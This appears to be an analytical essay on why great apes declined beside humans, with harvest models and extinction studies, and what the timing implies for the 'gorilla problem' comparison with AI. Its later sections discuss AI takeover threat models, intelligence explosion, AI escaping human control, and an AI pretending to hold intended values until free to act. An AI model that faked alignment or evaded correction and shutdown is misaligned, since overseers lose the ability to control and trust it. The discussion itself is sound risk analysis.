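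The Neanderthals may have died out because there were so few of them. In 2019, Krist Vaesen and colleagues simulated Neanderthal populations of 50 to 5,000 people with no modern humans present. Inbreeding alone wiped out only the smallest populations. When they added random variation in births and deaths and the difficulty of finding mates in a sparse population, populations of every size they tried could die out within 10,000 years. DNA from a late Neanderthal in southern France also suggests isolation. Ludovic Slimak and colleagues reported in 2024 that its lineage had apparently not exchanged genes with its neighbours for about 50,000 years.

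Neanderthals had survived at low numbers for a very long time, so it is very unlikely that they died out by chance just as modern humans spread through Europe. Most likely, they were already vulnerable and modern humans made their situation worse by taking food and territory or by absorbing some of their groups. Even a slight disadvantage would have been enough to drive them to extinction.

Neanderthals show that a species can disappear beside a small human population even when the cognitive gap is small. But they are a poor model for apes in one respect, because they competed with modern humans for the same prey and caves. Gorillas live largely on leaves and stems that people don't eat, so ice-age foragers had little reason to compete with them. Having similar minds may have made modern humans more dangerous to Neanderthals, because both species wanted the same food and shelter.

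### Why did Africa lose fewer large animals?

Africa lost far fewer large mammals than most other continents. Anthony Barnosky and colleagues reported in a 2004 review that Australia had lost 88% of its genera (groups of closely related species) of large mammals, South America 83%, North America 72% and Africa about a fifth.

The usual explanation is that African animals evolved alongside human hunters. Early humans were probably poor hunters at first and improved over more than a million years, which gave prey time to become wary. Animals in Australia and the Americas had no such time before skilled hunters arrived. Another version is that the most vulnerable African species had died out before modern humans appeared, so the survivors were the ones best able to cope.

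The evidence that early humans caused extinctions is mixed. Søren Faurby and colleagues found in 2020 that extinctions of large carnivores in eastern Africa correlated more closely with the growth of early human brains than with changes in climate or vegetation. They suggest that early humans stole the carnivores' kills. But Tyler Faith and colleagues showed in 2018 that the number of very large plant-eating species in eastern Africa began to fall about 4.6 million years ago, long before anyone could have hunted such animals. They attribute the decline to spreading grassland. Brain size and carnivore losses both changed gradually over millions of years, so they could correlate without one causing the other.

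Long familiarity with people is a weaker explanation for the survival of apes. Some chimpanzees in remote forests of the Republic of the Congo have approached researchers to look at them instead of fleeing, showing no sign of an inherited fear of humans. The explanation also has trouble in Asia. An older human species, *Homo erectus*, reached Java more than a million years ago, yet orangutans vanished from the island in the last ice age. *Homo erectus* may have seldom hunted in closed forest, but the same could be true of early humans in Africa.

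Few people lived in Africa's forests, and this may have protected apes better than wariness did. In 2002, Christopher Johnson compared the large mammals that died out in the late Pleistocene with those that survived. Slow breeders were much more likely to disappear, whatever their size. The slow breeders that survived mostly lived in trees, deep forest or high mountains, or were active at night, so people would have met them less often. African apes fit this pattern well.

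Low human density can't be the whole explanation for the apes' survival, because the moa died out where people were even sparser. New Zealand's average density obscures how easily hunters could reach the open eastern lowlands and burn the forest there. A Congo forager who hunted on foot within a few days of a river might never have reached most of the region's gorillas. The apes' survival probably depended on how much of their forest hunters regularly used, which population density does not measure.

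Low human density also can't explain why elephants, giraffes and rhinoceroses survived on the savannas, where more people lived. Long familiarity with hunters, or the earlier loss of vulnerable species, is a better explanation. The lack of people in much of the forest is a more convincing explanation for the survival of apes, but it no longer protected them once roads and guns arrived.

Extinction counts also understate the decline of Africa's animals. Bergman and colleagues found that Africa's surviving large mammals declined more steeply in the late Pleistocene, as those elsewhere did. If that result is right, most African species avoided extinction but became much rarer, long before anyone farmed there.

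## Can the cognitive gap be separated from the scale of expansion?

The dates of the ape declines cannot separate the cognitive gap from the scale of expansion, because people's inborn capacities hardly changed while their numbers and tools grew. Comparisons between species are more useful, and they suggest that whether a species survives alongside people depends more on how fast it breeds, and on whether people kill it or want its land, than on the size of the cognitive gap.

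### Three views of the cause

People who agree on the dates can still explain them in three ways:

- Delayed effect: the cognitive gap is the cause, and expansion is how it eventually harmed the apes. Once people had modern minds, growth to billions with chainsaws was likely sooner or later.
- Precondition: expansion is the cause, and the gap only made it possible. A house fire needs oxygen, but nobody investigating one blames the oxygen.
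- Multiplier: the gap and the scale of expansion multiply each other. A thousand extra people do more harm if they can invent guns, and inventive minds do little harm if only a few people have them.

All three views fit a late decline. On the delayed-effect view, the harm can begin after a lag of any length. On the precondition view, apes should decline when human numbers, weapons or land use increase, and recover when these fall. The multiplier view implies the same timing as the precondition view, because the cognitive gap stays constant and only the scale of expansion changes.

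Suppose harm equals the cognitive gap times the scale of expansion, and the scale grows fiftyfold. Harm then grows fiftyfold whether the gap is 10 or 20, so we cannot infer the size of the gap from the dates of the decline.

This also means that neither cause has a fixed share of the blame. The psychologist Donald Hebb is said to have made this point about nature and nurture by asking whether length or width contributes more to the area of a rectangle. But when two rectangles have the same width, any difference in area comes from their length. Similarly, scale explains why apes declined faster in 1980 than in 980, though any explanation of why people decide what happens to apes, and not the reverse, has to include inborn capacity.

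The delayed-effect and precondition views disagree about how likely expansion was once modern minds existed. People began farming independently in several parts of the world during the Holocene, which suggests that expansion was likely under the right conditions. But nobody is known to have farmed in the tens of thousands of years before. Peter Richerson, Robert Boyd and Robert Bettinger argued in 2001 that ice-age climates were too unstable for farming and the air too low in carbon dioxide. If they are right, modern minds were not enough for farming until the climate changed. It is harder to judge how likely industry was, because it began once and then spread.

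### How fixed brains gained power

Cumulative culture explains how people could become far more powerful without any change in their brains. In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich attributes human dominance to "collective brains" rather than innate intelligence. A society can build a rifle from thousands of earlier inventions, though no single person could invent one from nothing.

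The pace depends partly on how many people share what they know. More people make more discoveries, and a skill is less likely to be lost when an expert dies. Harvard Magazine's *What Makes Humans Smart?* (2023) cites studies of traditional tools in Oceania as evidence. In one, from 2010, Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd compared fishing equipment in ten island societies. Malekula, with about 1,100 people, had 13 kinds of tool, and Hawaii, with about 275,000, had 71.

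Critics doubt that population size matters so much. Krist Vaesen, Mark Collard and colleagues argued in 2016 that population size is a poor predictor of how complex hunter-gatherers' tools are, and that the environment is often a better one. They also dispute Henrich's explanation of why Tasmanians had a much simpler toolkit than mainland Australians. Henrich thinks that rising seas left too few Tasmanians to keep complex skills alive. The anthropologist Dwight Read replies that their tools suited the food they ate. If the critics are right, knowledge still accumulates, but not necessarily faster as the population grows.

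The evidence on individual ability is also mixed. Darwinian Business' *Collective Brains* (2016) describes tests that Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave to 106 chimpanzees, 105 two-year-old children and 32 orangutans. The children were far better at learning from others, but did about as well as the chimpanzees on problems involving objects and space. The tests probably understate the gap between adults, because two-year-olds have many years of mental development ahead.

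*Henrich's The Secret of Our Success* (Collins, 2016) mentions tests in which chimpanzees beat people, such as recalling the order of numerals flashed briefly on a screen. But Collins hints that he doubts chimpanzees match people in raw brain power. Later experiments support this doubt, since they found that people can match the best-known chimpanzee at the numeral task if they practise.

Even if Henrich is right, the cognitive gap still matters. The ability to copy accurately and to choose whom to copy is largely inborn, so it is part of the gap as defined here. Henrich also argues that culture drove genetic evolution, because people who were better at learning from others left more children. The gap was therefore partly a product of earlier culture over hundreds of thousands of years, although it has been close to fixed for the last few thousand.

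Cumulative culture can also produce a long delay followed by rapid growth. Suppose that a population's percentage growth rate is proportional to its size, because more people find more ways to produce food. Each doubling then takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes 20,000 years, the tenth takes about 39 years. The population grows about a thousandfold in just under 40,000 years, and the last two doublings together take less than 120 years.

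The economist Michael Kremer found in 1993 that a model of this kind roughly fits estimates of world population until recent decades, when people began having fewer children. The early estimates are little better than guesses, and the curve leaves out reversals such as the collapse in the Congo forest after 400 CE. But the delayed-effect view requires only that human numbers could explode late without a late change in human minds, and the model shows that this is possible.

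### A simple harvest model

A simple model shows how growing human pressure can turn long coexistence into collapse. Let *N* be the number of apes, *K* the number their forest can support, *r* their yearly growth rate when they are few, and *h* the offtake, the share that people kill or capture each year. The yearly change in the number of apes is:

*rN*(1 − *N*/*K*) − *hN*

Growth slows as the forest fills up. The population stops changing when births minus natural deaths equal the number people take, which happens at *N* = *K*(1 − *h*/*r*). If *h* equals or exceeds *r*, the apes eventually die out.

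With an illustrative *r* of 2%, an offtake of 0.5% a year leaves the population at 75% of *K*, and 1% leaves it at half. At 2.5% the apes die out, but slowly. A population that starts at *K* is down to about 24% of *K* after a century and nearly 2% after five centuries.

Offtake rises with the number of people and the efficiency of their weapons. Suppose people with simple spears, living at a density of one per ten square kilometres, take 0.5% of the apes a year. If the forest can support one ape per square kilometre, that is about one ape a year for every 27 people. Weapons that are twice as efficient raise the offtake to 1%. If human density then rises to two and a half times its starting level, the offtake reaches 2.5% and the apes eventually die out. Clearing forest also lowers *K*, the number of apes the forest can support. At an offtake of 1%, clearing half the forest leaves only a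 quarter of the original population.

None of these changes requires people to become more intelligent. The model also shows why long coexistence is poor evidence that people did little harm. Apes could have lived beside hunters for 40,000 years at half their natural number, and a naturalist arriving in 1850 would probably have assumed that number was normal.

The outcome is less stable if hunters seek a fixed number of apes each year rather than taking a fixed share. A fixed share fits hunters who shoot any ape they meet while looking for pigs, while a fixed number might fit a steady trade in skulls or infants. The apes can replace at most *rK*/4 a year, or 50 if *K* is 10,000, so a tiny increase in demand could end a very long coexistence. Starting from a population at *K*, taking 49 a year leaves a stable population of about 5,700, but taking 51 eventually wipes out the apes.

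In the fixed-share version, a population below *K* cannot shrink faster than the offtake rate. Most surveys since 1980 show losses of 2% to 7% a year, which implies an offtake rate at least that high unless forest loss or disease caused part of the decline. Apes could not have survived such losses for thousands of years.

### What orangutan simulations found

More detailed simulations support the idea that orangutans cannot withstand an offtake of more than about 2%. Spehar and colleagues cite a limit of 2% to 3% from *Orangutan population biology, life history, and conservation* (Marshall, Lacy and colleagues, 2009). Marshall, Lacy and colleagues built a model from data on orangutan births and deaths, then varied the threats.

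Seaman, Voigt and colleagues (2024), in *Capacity for recovery in Bornean orangutan populations*, added a map of Borneo's forests. They simulated individual females that could move between patches of forest and had about a one-in-six chance of giving birth each year. They ran each scenario 50 times over 250 years, or about ten generations. In the table, the formula uses an *r* of 2% and starts with a full forest.

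| Yearly offtake | Formula: share of *K* left after 250 years | Formula: share of *K* left in the long run | Seaman and colleagues: change after 250 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% | Up 123–159% |
| 0.5% | 75% | 75% | No simulation |
| 1% | 52% | 50% | Up 60–71% |
| 2% | 17% | None | Down 73–79% |
| 2.5% | 7% | None | No simulation |
| 4% | 0.3% | None | Down more than 99% |
| 10% | None | None | Extinct in every run |

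The simulated populations could grow because they began with empty forest to spread into. The simulations and the formula agree well for offtakes of 2% and above, but the formula seems to overstate the effect of lighter hunting. For the largest subspecies, an offtake of 1% left 28% fewer orangutans than no offtake, whereas the formula implies about 50% fewer. One likely reason is that crowding slows orangutan breeding mainly when the forest is nearly full, so a moderately reduced population grows faster than the formula assumes. Small offtakes in the past may therefore have done less damage than the formula suggests, but larger ones are about as dangerous as it suggests.

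The present offtake on Borneo is uncertain, but Seaman and colleagues say it probably exceeds 5%. Their range of rates comes from an earlier study, whose estimates depend on how many cases investigators detect. The offtake is about 1% if they detect one case in ten, and 10% if they detect about one in eighty. The figures also include orangutans that rescuers capture and move elsewhere. In National Geographic's *Nearly 150,000 Bornean Orangutans Lost Since 1999, Cutting Population By Half* (2018), Maria Voigt says villagers may kill no more than three or four in every hundred each year, but that this is enough to cause a decline.

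### Different species beside the same people

Gibbons and macaques outlasted orangutans in many parts of Southeast Asia, although macaques have smaller brains and generally do worse on tests of reasoning. If a wider cognitive gap put animals in more danger, monkeys should have disappeared before apes.

Breeding rates explain the difference much better. If macaques can grow by 10% a year when they are few, an offtake of 2.5% leaves them at 75% of *K*, while the same offtake eventually wipes out orangutans. Gibbons breed more slowly than macaques, but they are harder to hunt than orangutans, so hunters probably took a smaller share of them. Climate may also have contributed.

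Rats are an even clearer case. The cognitive gap between people and rats is wider still, and people have poisoned and trapped them for centuries. But rats can have several large litters a year, so a few survivors can replace most of a population within months. People also supply rats with food and shelter, so human expansion raises *K* for rats while lowering it for apes. Expansion can therefore help or harm a species, depending on what that species needs.

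People can still eliminate rats from a place when they decide to. Conservationists dropped poisoned bait across the South Atlantic island of South Georgia and declared it free of rodents in 2018. Rats survive elsewhere partly because nobody has thought killing all of them was worth the cost.

The cognitive gap could still matter as a threshold, with apes, monkeys and rats all so far behind people that the differences between them hardly count. This view is reasonable, but if it is right, the gap cannot explain which of them survive.

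In the harvest model, a taboo on killing apes, like the one in Fouta Djallon, lowers *h* without changing human numbers or intelligence. Mitani and colleagues report that apes can persist in landscapes that people have heavily altered if nobody hunts or harasses them. Some orangutans have survived and bred in broken-up forest for more than twenty years. This evidence does not isolate the effect of taboos, because places with strong taboos may also differ in terrain, crops or other sources of meat.

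### When the dominant species is different

These comparisons all involve modern humans, so they cannot show what would happen if the dominant species had a different mind. Earlier humans provide one rough comparison. Orangutans remained widespread for more than a million years after *Homo erectus* reached Southeast Asia. Spehar and colleagues say that, on current evidence, earlier humans either did not regularly hunt large animals or did not hunt them efficiently enough to wipe them out locally. But modern humans had better weapons and probably larger populations, as well as different minds. Because the cognitive gap and the scale of expansion changed together, nobody can tell how much each mattered.

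Chimpanzees show that a predator can do serious harm without human intelligence. At Ngogo, in Uganda's Kibale National Park, an unusually large community hunted red colobus monkeys. Jeremiah Lwanga and colleagues reported in 2011 that the monkeys' numbers had fallen by nearly 90% in about 33 years, and that the chimpanzees were probably the main cause. But chimpanzees cannot use their success to build better weapons or farms and spread across a continent. Their numbers were enough to cause a local collapse, but a global collapse seems to require something like cumulative culture. This fits the multiplier view best, although the precondition view can also explain it.

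### Brains, bodies and breeding

Studies of many species can use brain size as a rough measure of intelligence to test whether intelligence protects animals today. Stanford News' *Brain size might put mammals at extinction risk, Stanford research shows* reports that living mammals with larger brains for their body size are more likely to be endangered, though the cause is unclear.

Slow breeding is probably one cause. Gonzalez-Voyer, González-Suárez and colleagues (2016), in *Larger brain size indirectly increases vulnerability to extinction in mammals*, compared 474 species to test whether brain size was linked to extinction risk directly or through other traits. Larger-brained mammals had longer pregnancies, weaned their young later and had smaller litters, and these traits raised their risk. Brain size had no direct effect across all mammals, but in primates it was also directly associated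 with risk. That association might reflect something the study did not measure, such as demand for infant apes as pets.

A recent study from Nigeria, which has both gorillas and chimpanzees, points the same way. *Assessing patterns of extinction risk amongst mammal species in Nigeria* (Asanbe, 2026) analysed 314 species and found that brain mass was the most consistent predictor of risk across different threats. However, this study is less reliable because it interprets a negative effect of body mass under farming as evidence that larger animals are in more danger, when it means they are in less danger.

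Extinctions in the more distant past show a different pattern. *Small brains predisposed Late Quaternary mammals to extinction* (Dembitzer, Castiglione and colleagues, 2022) compared 291 living mammal species with 50 that died out between about 115,000 and 500 years ago. After adjustment for body size and broad animal group, the survivors' brains were 53% larger on average. Accounting for the full family tree reduced the difference to 14%. Dembitzer and colleagues think that larger brains helped animals cope with new hunters and a changing climate, although body size mattered more.

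That result somewhat supports the idea that a narrower gap protects animals, but geography may explain part of it. Several of the groups with the smallest brains, such as giant sloths and giant relatives of wombats, lived in South America and Australia, where animals had never encountered people before modern humans arrived. UT Austin's *A Big Brain Was a Good Thing for Ancient Carnivores* describes a similar advantage over 40 million years, nearly all of it before modern humans existed, though doubling brain size made little difference among the largest tenth of carnivores.

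A large brain can therefore help a species adapt to gradual change and still leave it unable to replace the adults that people kill. Apes, the mammals closest to people in intelligence, are an extreme example. Their young need years to learn how to live in the forest, which is one reason mothers have so few infants.

Body size also helps predict extinction risk, but mainly across mammals as a whole. *Mammal extinctions and the increasing isolation of humans* found that across 1,251 mammal species, risk rose with body mass and the number of threats. Among the 92 primates, only the number of threats clearly predicted risk. The kind of threat also matters. *Threat Diversity Will Erode Mammalian Phylogenetic Diversity in the Near Future* cites evidence that hunting mainly endangers large primates, while logging endangers those that adapt poorly to new conditions.

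Slow breeding therefore predicts which species are in danger better than the cognitive gap does, and body size also helps predict this where people hunt. These traits of the threatened animal explain why orangutans disappear when macaques survive, but not why people became able to threaten both. In the harvest model, breeding speed sets *r*, while human numbers, tools and choices determine *h*. The cognitive gap matters because it allowed people to develop those tools and support those numbers.

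Overlapping needs, like those of Neanderthals and modern humans, are harder to measure, and these studies did not test them directly. Farming and industry created a new overlap between people and apes by making the land itself valuable. *Generalized Drivers in the Mammalian Endangerment Process* (González-Suárez and Revilla, 2014) found that large, widespread mammals tend to face both direct exploitation and habitat change, whereas small mammals with narrow ranges mainly face habitat change. Orangutans face both threats. Most live in lowland forest, where companies also want to plant oil palm. When clearing drives orangutans into crops, farmers and plantation workers sometimes kill them as pests.

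## What does the timing imply for the comparison with AI?

The gorilla problem is about who controls a species' future, so it does not depend on when gorillas became scarce. The timing matters more to the questions of whether people would recognise a dangerous AI early enough and what they could then limit.

Russell introduced the problem in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. In a passage that Transpolitica's *The Control Problem* quotes, he attributes human control over other species to human intelligence. He then points out that the gorillas' ancestors accidentally started the lineage that led to humans about ten million years ago, and asks how gorillas would feel about that today. He answers that they now have no future beyond what humans allow.

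The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the comparison in *Superintelligence* (2014), where he writes that the fate of gorillas depends more on humans than on gorillas, and that humanity's fate would depend in the same way on a superintelligent machine. In his preface, he writes that a modest advantage in general intelligence led people to develop language, technology and complex societies, and that the advantage compounded as each generation built on the last. A late decline in ape numbers fits this gradual account well.

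Bostrom has also used a version of the comparison that relies on population size. According to The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday*, he sometimes contrasts people, who dominate the planet, with gorillas, who are close to annihilation. "Close to annihilation" describes Cross River gorillas better than western gorillas as a whole. If gorillas were as numerous as ever, this contrast would fail, but they would still depend on human decisions.

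### Losing control before losing numbers

Gorillas never planned their future, and drought and disease affected them long before people did. But human decisions now determine whether gorillas survive, and gorillas can do almost nothing to influence those decisions. A species can lose control in this sense even while its numbers grow. More than 20 billion chickens are alive today, and people decide how nearly all of them live and die.

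The gorillas' loss of control is hard to date because people can have the power to destroy a population for a long time without using it. A few hunters with spears could probably have wiped out the apes in one forest tens of thousands of years ago. But before there were guns, roads and governments, nobody knew where all the gorillas lived, and nobody could have exterminated or protected them all. Gorillas probably lost control one forest at a time, in many places well before their numbers fell.

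If control can disappear before any harm occurs, a period in which AI does little harm is weak evidence that people are still in charge, though it isn't evidence that they have lost control. A better test is whether people can still correct an AI system, shut it down or manage without it. Gorillas would have been unable to correct or stop humans long before the first survey of Gabon.

### Why the delay might be reassuring

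On the reassuring reading, people's intelligence by itself gave them little power over apes. The danger came with accumulated technology and heavy use of resources, which people can observe and limit. I'm not aware of a major work that argues this from the dates of ape declines, but two well-known essays on AI support the claim about intelligence.

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, disputes the idea that humans overtook other species because individual humans are more intelligent. She compares Alice, a Stone Age genius, with Bob, an average American today. Alice might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from overseas. Bob's advantage comes from discoveries other people made and passed on, and from banks, trade and instant messaging. An AI with the intelligence of one person and none of these benefits would do about as well as Alice.

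Access to modern society doesn't give a clever individual much more power than everyone else. Someone twice as intelligent as any other person could buy a larger share of existing technology, but would not get technology that was twice as good. Grace points out that the Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the mathematician John von Neumann working on it. She therefore doubts that a few systems somewhat more intelligent than people could quickly take over the world, but she thinks AI systems with the combined ability of a million human civilisations probably could.

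An AI's power would also depend on what people let it do. If it cannot own property and its owners keep what it earns, it may do a lot of valuable work without becoming more powerful.

Grace's essay lists gaps in the case for AI catastrophe but does not conclude that AI is safe. Her best guess is that AI systems would be better than people at using humanity's stock of knowledge and at coordinating with each other. If so, people get little protection from the fact that their power came from shared knowledge. She considers existential risk from AI a reasonable concern, but does not see how anyone could think it overwhelmingly likely.

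In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) object to treating AI as "akin to a separate species" and compare it with electricity and the internet. They distinguish capability, or what a system can do, from power, or how much it can change the world. They attribute human power to the use of tools rather than raw intelligence, arguing that people today have much the same biology as ancient people but can alter the planet's climate. The argument about apes has the same structure.

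They expect people and organisations to keep most of the control. They predict that more and more human work will consist of working with AI and controlling it (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). Kapoor also argued in a Carnegie Endowment podcast that even capable systems can't wield power in the world without human and institutional choices.

Narayanan and Kapoor favour measures such as audits, monitoring, fail-safes and giving each system only the access it needs. They are wary of restricting who can have advanced AI, because they think this would concentrate power and create single points of failure. Their essay therefore offers little support for using what happened to apes as a reason to cap computing power.

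Part of their case is that people adopt new technology slowly. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan noted that about 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Those figures come from a 2024 survey, so they are a poor guide to current use.

The record for apes supports the first part of the reassuring reading better than the second. Accumulated technology made people far more dangerous to apes. But orangutans lost most of their range before farming, probably with some human involvement, and a few thousand people at most exterminated the moa. Anyone watching for heavy use of resources would have missed both losses.

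*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply by oliviahelens to Narayanan and Kapoor, criticises the inference from AI's gradual impact that it resembles earlier technologies. The history of apes illustrates the problem. For most of the time that people and apes shared the Congo forest, an observer could have mistaken people for one more predator. That would have fairly described their effect on most apes at the time, but it would have been a very bad guide to what people would do later.

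In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor found some common ground with several of the people who wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and escape human control. In a joint statement, they agreed that AI would be a normal technology until "strong AGI" arrived, meaning roughly AI that can match people at almost everything. They also agreed that strong AGI would not be a normal technology if companies developed and deployed it in the near future. The reassuring reading is therefore most convincing for systems that are still far less capable than people.

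### Why the delay might not repeat

On the alarming reading, people took a long time to become dangerous because they breed, learn and build slowly. Software can multiply much faster and starts with the knowledge people have already accumulated, so AI could take far less time to become dangerous.

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) points out that farming, science and computers helped people make further discoveries, but people could not use the gains to enlarge or speed up their brains. An AI might use its gains to improve its own software or run on more computers. He therefore expects its abilities to grow much faster than human abilities did.

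How much faster depends on how much new ability each round of improvement produces. Yudkowsky borrows the symbol *k* from nuclear physics, where it is the average number of neutrons that result from each neutron in a chain reaction. He describes three possibilities for AI:

- Fizzle (*k* below 1): each improvement leads to a smaller one, and progress soon stalls.
- Combustion (*k* slightly above 1): AI speeds up economic growth, but gradually enough for people to have some chance to react.
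- Explosion (*k* far above 1): an AI improves itself so quickly that it leaves people behind.

Yudkowsky thinks an explosion is likely, though he presents the size of the returns as an open problem.

The speed of growth depends on the time between rounds as well as on *k*. In the first human-made chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942, *k* was 1.0006 and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. It grew that slowly only because a small share of the neutrons appeared after a delay. With the same *k* and no delay, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky warns that he is not claiming AI will behave like uranium, but the example shows that a delay can hide how fast a process could go.

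If each round of improvement adds 10% to a population's abilities, doubling them takes about seven rounds. That is about 180 years if a round lasts a human generation of 25 years, or about seven months if a round lasts a month. These numbers are only illustrative, since nobody knows whether AI could keep gaining 10% a round.

Fast rounds also make the process harder to observe. Yudkowsky argues that an AI would prefer a return of 0.1% an hour to a hundredfold return in a year, because 0.1% an hour compounds to more than 6,000-fold over the same year. It would therefore improve its software or rent computers before it built chip factories. If he is right, an AI could become much more capable without the new buildings and power lines that would warn people.

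### Was the human leap a one-time event?

The alarming reading assumes that AI could gain an advantage over people comparable to the one people gained over apes. Vinding (2020) rejects this assumption in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*. He calls the difference in understanding and technology between chimpanzees and humans a step from zero to one, because humans use symbolic language and build on each other's inventions, which chimpanzees do very little or not at all. Nobody can repeat that step, since even an AI that did these things better than people would not be the first to do them.

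Yudkowsky considers a similar objection. He accepts that the Moon landing is a poor measure of what a single human brain can do, because there are many more humans than chimpanzees and humans share what they know. But he suggests that people may be only 1% of the way past the threshold for sharing knowledge. Thousands of copies of Einstein that could transfer whole skills to each other would be much further past it.

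He then questions his own suggestion, because the first 1% may bring most of the benefit. In that case, a thousand minds that share knowledge perfectly could still lose to a hundred million that share it badly. But he also asks why the printing press led to such large gains if speech and writing had already crossed the threshold. The press is weak evidence, since industrialisation came about three centuries after it and had many other causes.

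A comment on *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* makes a similar point. The commenter expects AI to be much better than people at storing and passing on knowledge, partly because software does not age and can run in many copies. But the commenter doubts that this would matter as much as the difference between accumulating knowledge and hardly accumulating any.

Quintin Pope explains in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* why human abilities grew so suddenly compared with the pace of evolution. Animals learn a great deal during their lives, but their genes pass on almost none of it, so before cumulative culture most of that learning was lost when they died. Developers already train AI on the knowledge people have saved, so Pope thinks AI has no similar store of lost learning to draw on. He still thinks AI could progress quickly for other reasons. His argument is weaker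 for what an AI works out while in use, because much of that is lost unless someone saves it.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, gave another explanation in his 2018 essay "Takeoff speeds". *Continuing the takeoffs debate* quotes his argument that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for the ability to develop technology, do science or accumulate culture, so simple changes could have made them much better at all three. Because people do select AI for usefulness, Christiano expects its usefulness to improve more smoothly.

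Smooth progress could still be fast. Christiano predicted that world output would double over a four-year period before it first doubled over a one-year period. He also expected very powerful AI to change the world before even more powerful AI arrived, which would give people some warning.

When Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated the essay, Yudkowsky replied that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human "brain tech" but nothing like 10% of the human impact on the environment. In his view, a small evolutionary change greatly widened what a brain could do, and AI developers might find a similar change. He accused Christiano of assuming smooth progress by default without explaining why AI should progress that way.

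The timing of human expansion weakens Yudkowsky's example. For nearly all of their history, people with modern minds had less than 10% of today's human impact. Comparing chimpanzees with an industrial society therefore combines the effect of evolving human minds with that of tens of thousands of years of accumulated knowledge. A fairer comparison would be between chimpanzees and Pleistocene hunter-gatherers. That difference was still large, since hunter-gatherers spread across most of the world, but it was much smaller than the difference between chimpanzees and a society with a space programme.

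This supports Christiano's view that the human case is a poor guide to sudden jumps in AI. The alarming reading could still be right, because AI would not need tens of thousands of years to accumulate knowledge that people have already written down.

### What expansion would mean for AI

Some of the things that slowed human expansion would slow AI too.

| What slowed people | Would it slow AI? |
|---|---|
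| Raising a new adult takes about 20 years | Hardly, if computers are available, because copying software takes minutes |
| Each person has to learn what others know | Not for knowledge the original already has; skills that nobody has written down may take longer |
| Discoveries require experiments | Yes in biology or engineering, where experiments take time; less in mathematics or software |
| Mines, factories and power stations take years to build | Yes, whenever AI needs more hardware than already exists |

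A rough calculation shows how much copying could matter. Training a language model takes about three times as much computation per token (a word or part of a word) as running it. Meta trained the largest version of Llama 3.1, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens. The same computation could therefore produce about 45 trillion tokens of output. A copy producing ten tokens a second continuously would generate about 315 million a year, so the training computation could run about 140,000 copies for a year.

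That estimate leaves out memory limits and the extra computation needed for long texts. The copies would have the same weaknesses, so they would be less useful than 140,000 different experts. But raising 140,000 people to adulthood takes two decades, while a company may be able to start running thousands of copies of a model within days of training it.

The hardware grows more slowly. The International Energy Agency estimated in 2025 that data centres had used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's total. It projected about 945 terawatt-hours for 2030, a growth rate of about 15% a year, which would double consumption every five years. The world's human population never grew by much more than 2% a year, a rate that doubles it in about 35 years.

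Electricity use is a poor measure of danger. Much of it goes to ordinary computing, such as storing files and streaming video, and nobody can tell from a power meter whether the electricity is going to that or to thousands of copies of an AI planning an attack. The number of copies is also a poor measure, because one system with access to a power grid could do more harm than a million that help with homework.

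For AI, the closest equivalent of better weapons is each copy's access to money, computer networks, laboratories and machines. People can restrict this access even while the number of copies grows, much as a taboo on killing chimpanzees protects them even where many people live. The restriction works only if the AI cannot get around it, so the cognitive gap matters again here.

### Where the comparison breaks down

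Apes did not make humans, and the gorillas' ancestors had no way to influence what humans would want. People do build and train AI, which Bostrom considers humanity's one advantage because they can try to shape a superintelligence before it exists.

How much this helps depends on how well training works. Grace compares learning human values with learning human faces. Systems trained on photographs almost never produce a face without a nose, so a system trained on human behaviour might learn values close enough to ours to be safe. But she acknowledges that an AI might understand its situation and pretend to have the intended values until it was free to act on others. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that current training methods do not reliably give an AI the goals its developers want. Apes did not train humans, so their history cannot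 settle this disagreement.

AI also depends on people in a way that people never depended on apes. It needs them to make chips, run power stations and repair machines, so an AI that destroyed humanity today would soon stop working. That protection would weaken as robots and other automated systems took over those jobs.

An AI may not need the land and food that people need, but a lack of competition at first is only limited reassurance. Ice-age foragers did not compete with gorillas for food either, and people later wanted the forest for other things.

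Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence could use more matter and energy for almost any goal, and that people might die as a side effect. Grace agrees that apparently compatible goals can conflict. Someone who wants everything to be red and someone who wants everything to be a cube can both be satisfied with red cubes, but they conflict if there is too little energy for both projects. But she doubts that many realistic goals would make taking over the universe worthwhile, since it would take enormous effort and resources. The disagreement depends mainly on how much effort and resources an AI would need for a takeover, and whether its goals would ever be satisfied.

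Serious harm doesn't require hostility. Oil palm companies clear forest to grow a crop, not to get rid of orangutans. An AI that was indifferent to people could be as dangerous as one that disliked them.

Humans are also a single case, and Yudkowsky acknowledges that all the most impressive gains from intelligence come from this one species. Grace offers elephants as a counterexample, since they are far more intelligent than gnats but do not rule them. Humans may dominate apes because they crossed a threshold of intelligence that elephants have not, or because of their hands, language and social life as much as their intelligence.

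AI can also be compared with corporations. Grace points out that corporations pursue goals and can do things that no individual could, yet people have mostly kept them under control. But corporations consist of people, who can refuse orders, leave or report wrongdoing, and copies of an AI might not do any of these things.

Yudkowsky is sceptical of forecasts based on similar past cases, because people choose different cases and get different answers. The economist Robin Hanson compares advanced AI with the arrival of farming, while the inventor Ray Kurzweil compares it with the steady improvement of computer chips. The history of people and apes has the same limitation. It is a single case, so nobody can tell whether a delay of tens of thousands of years was typical or unusually long, and the delay therefore cannot be used to estimate how much time people would have with AI.
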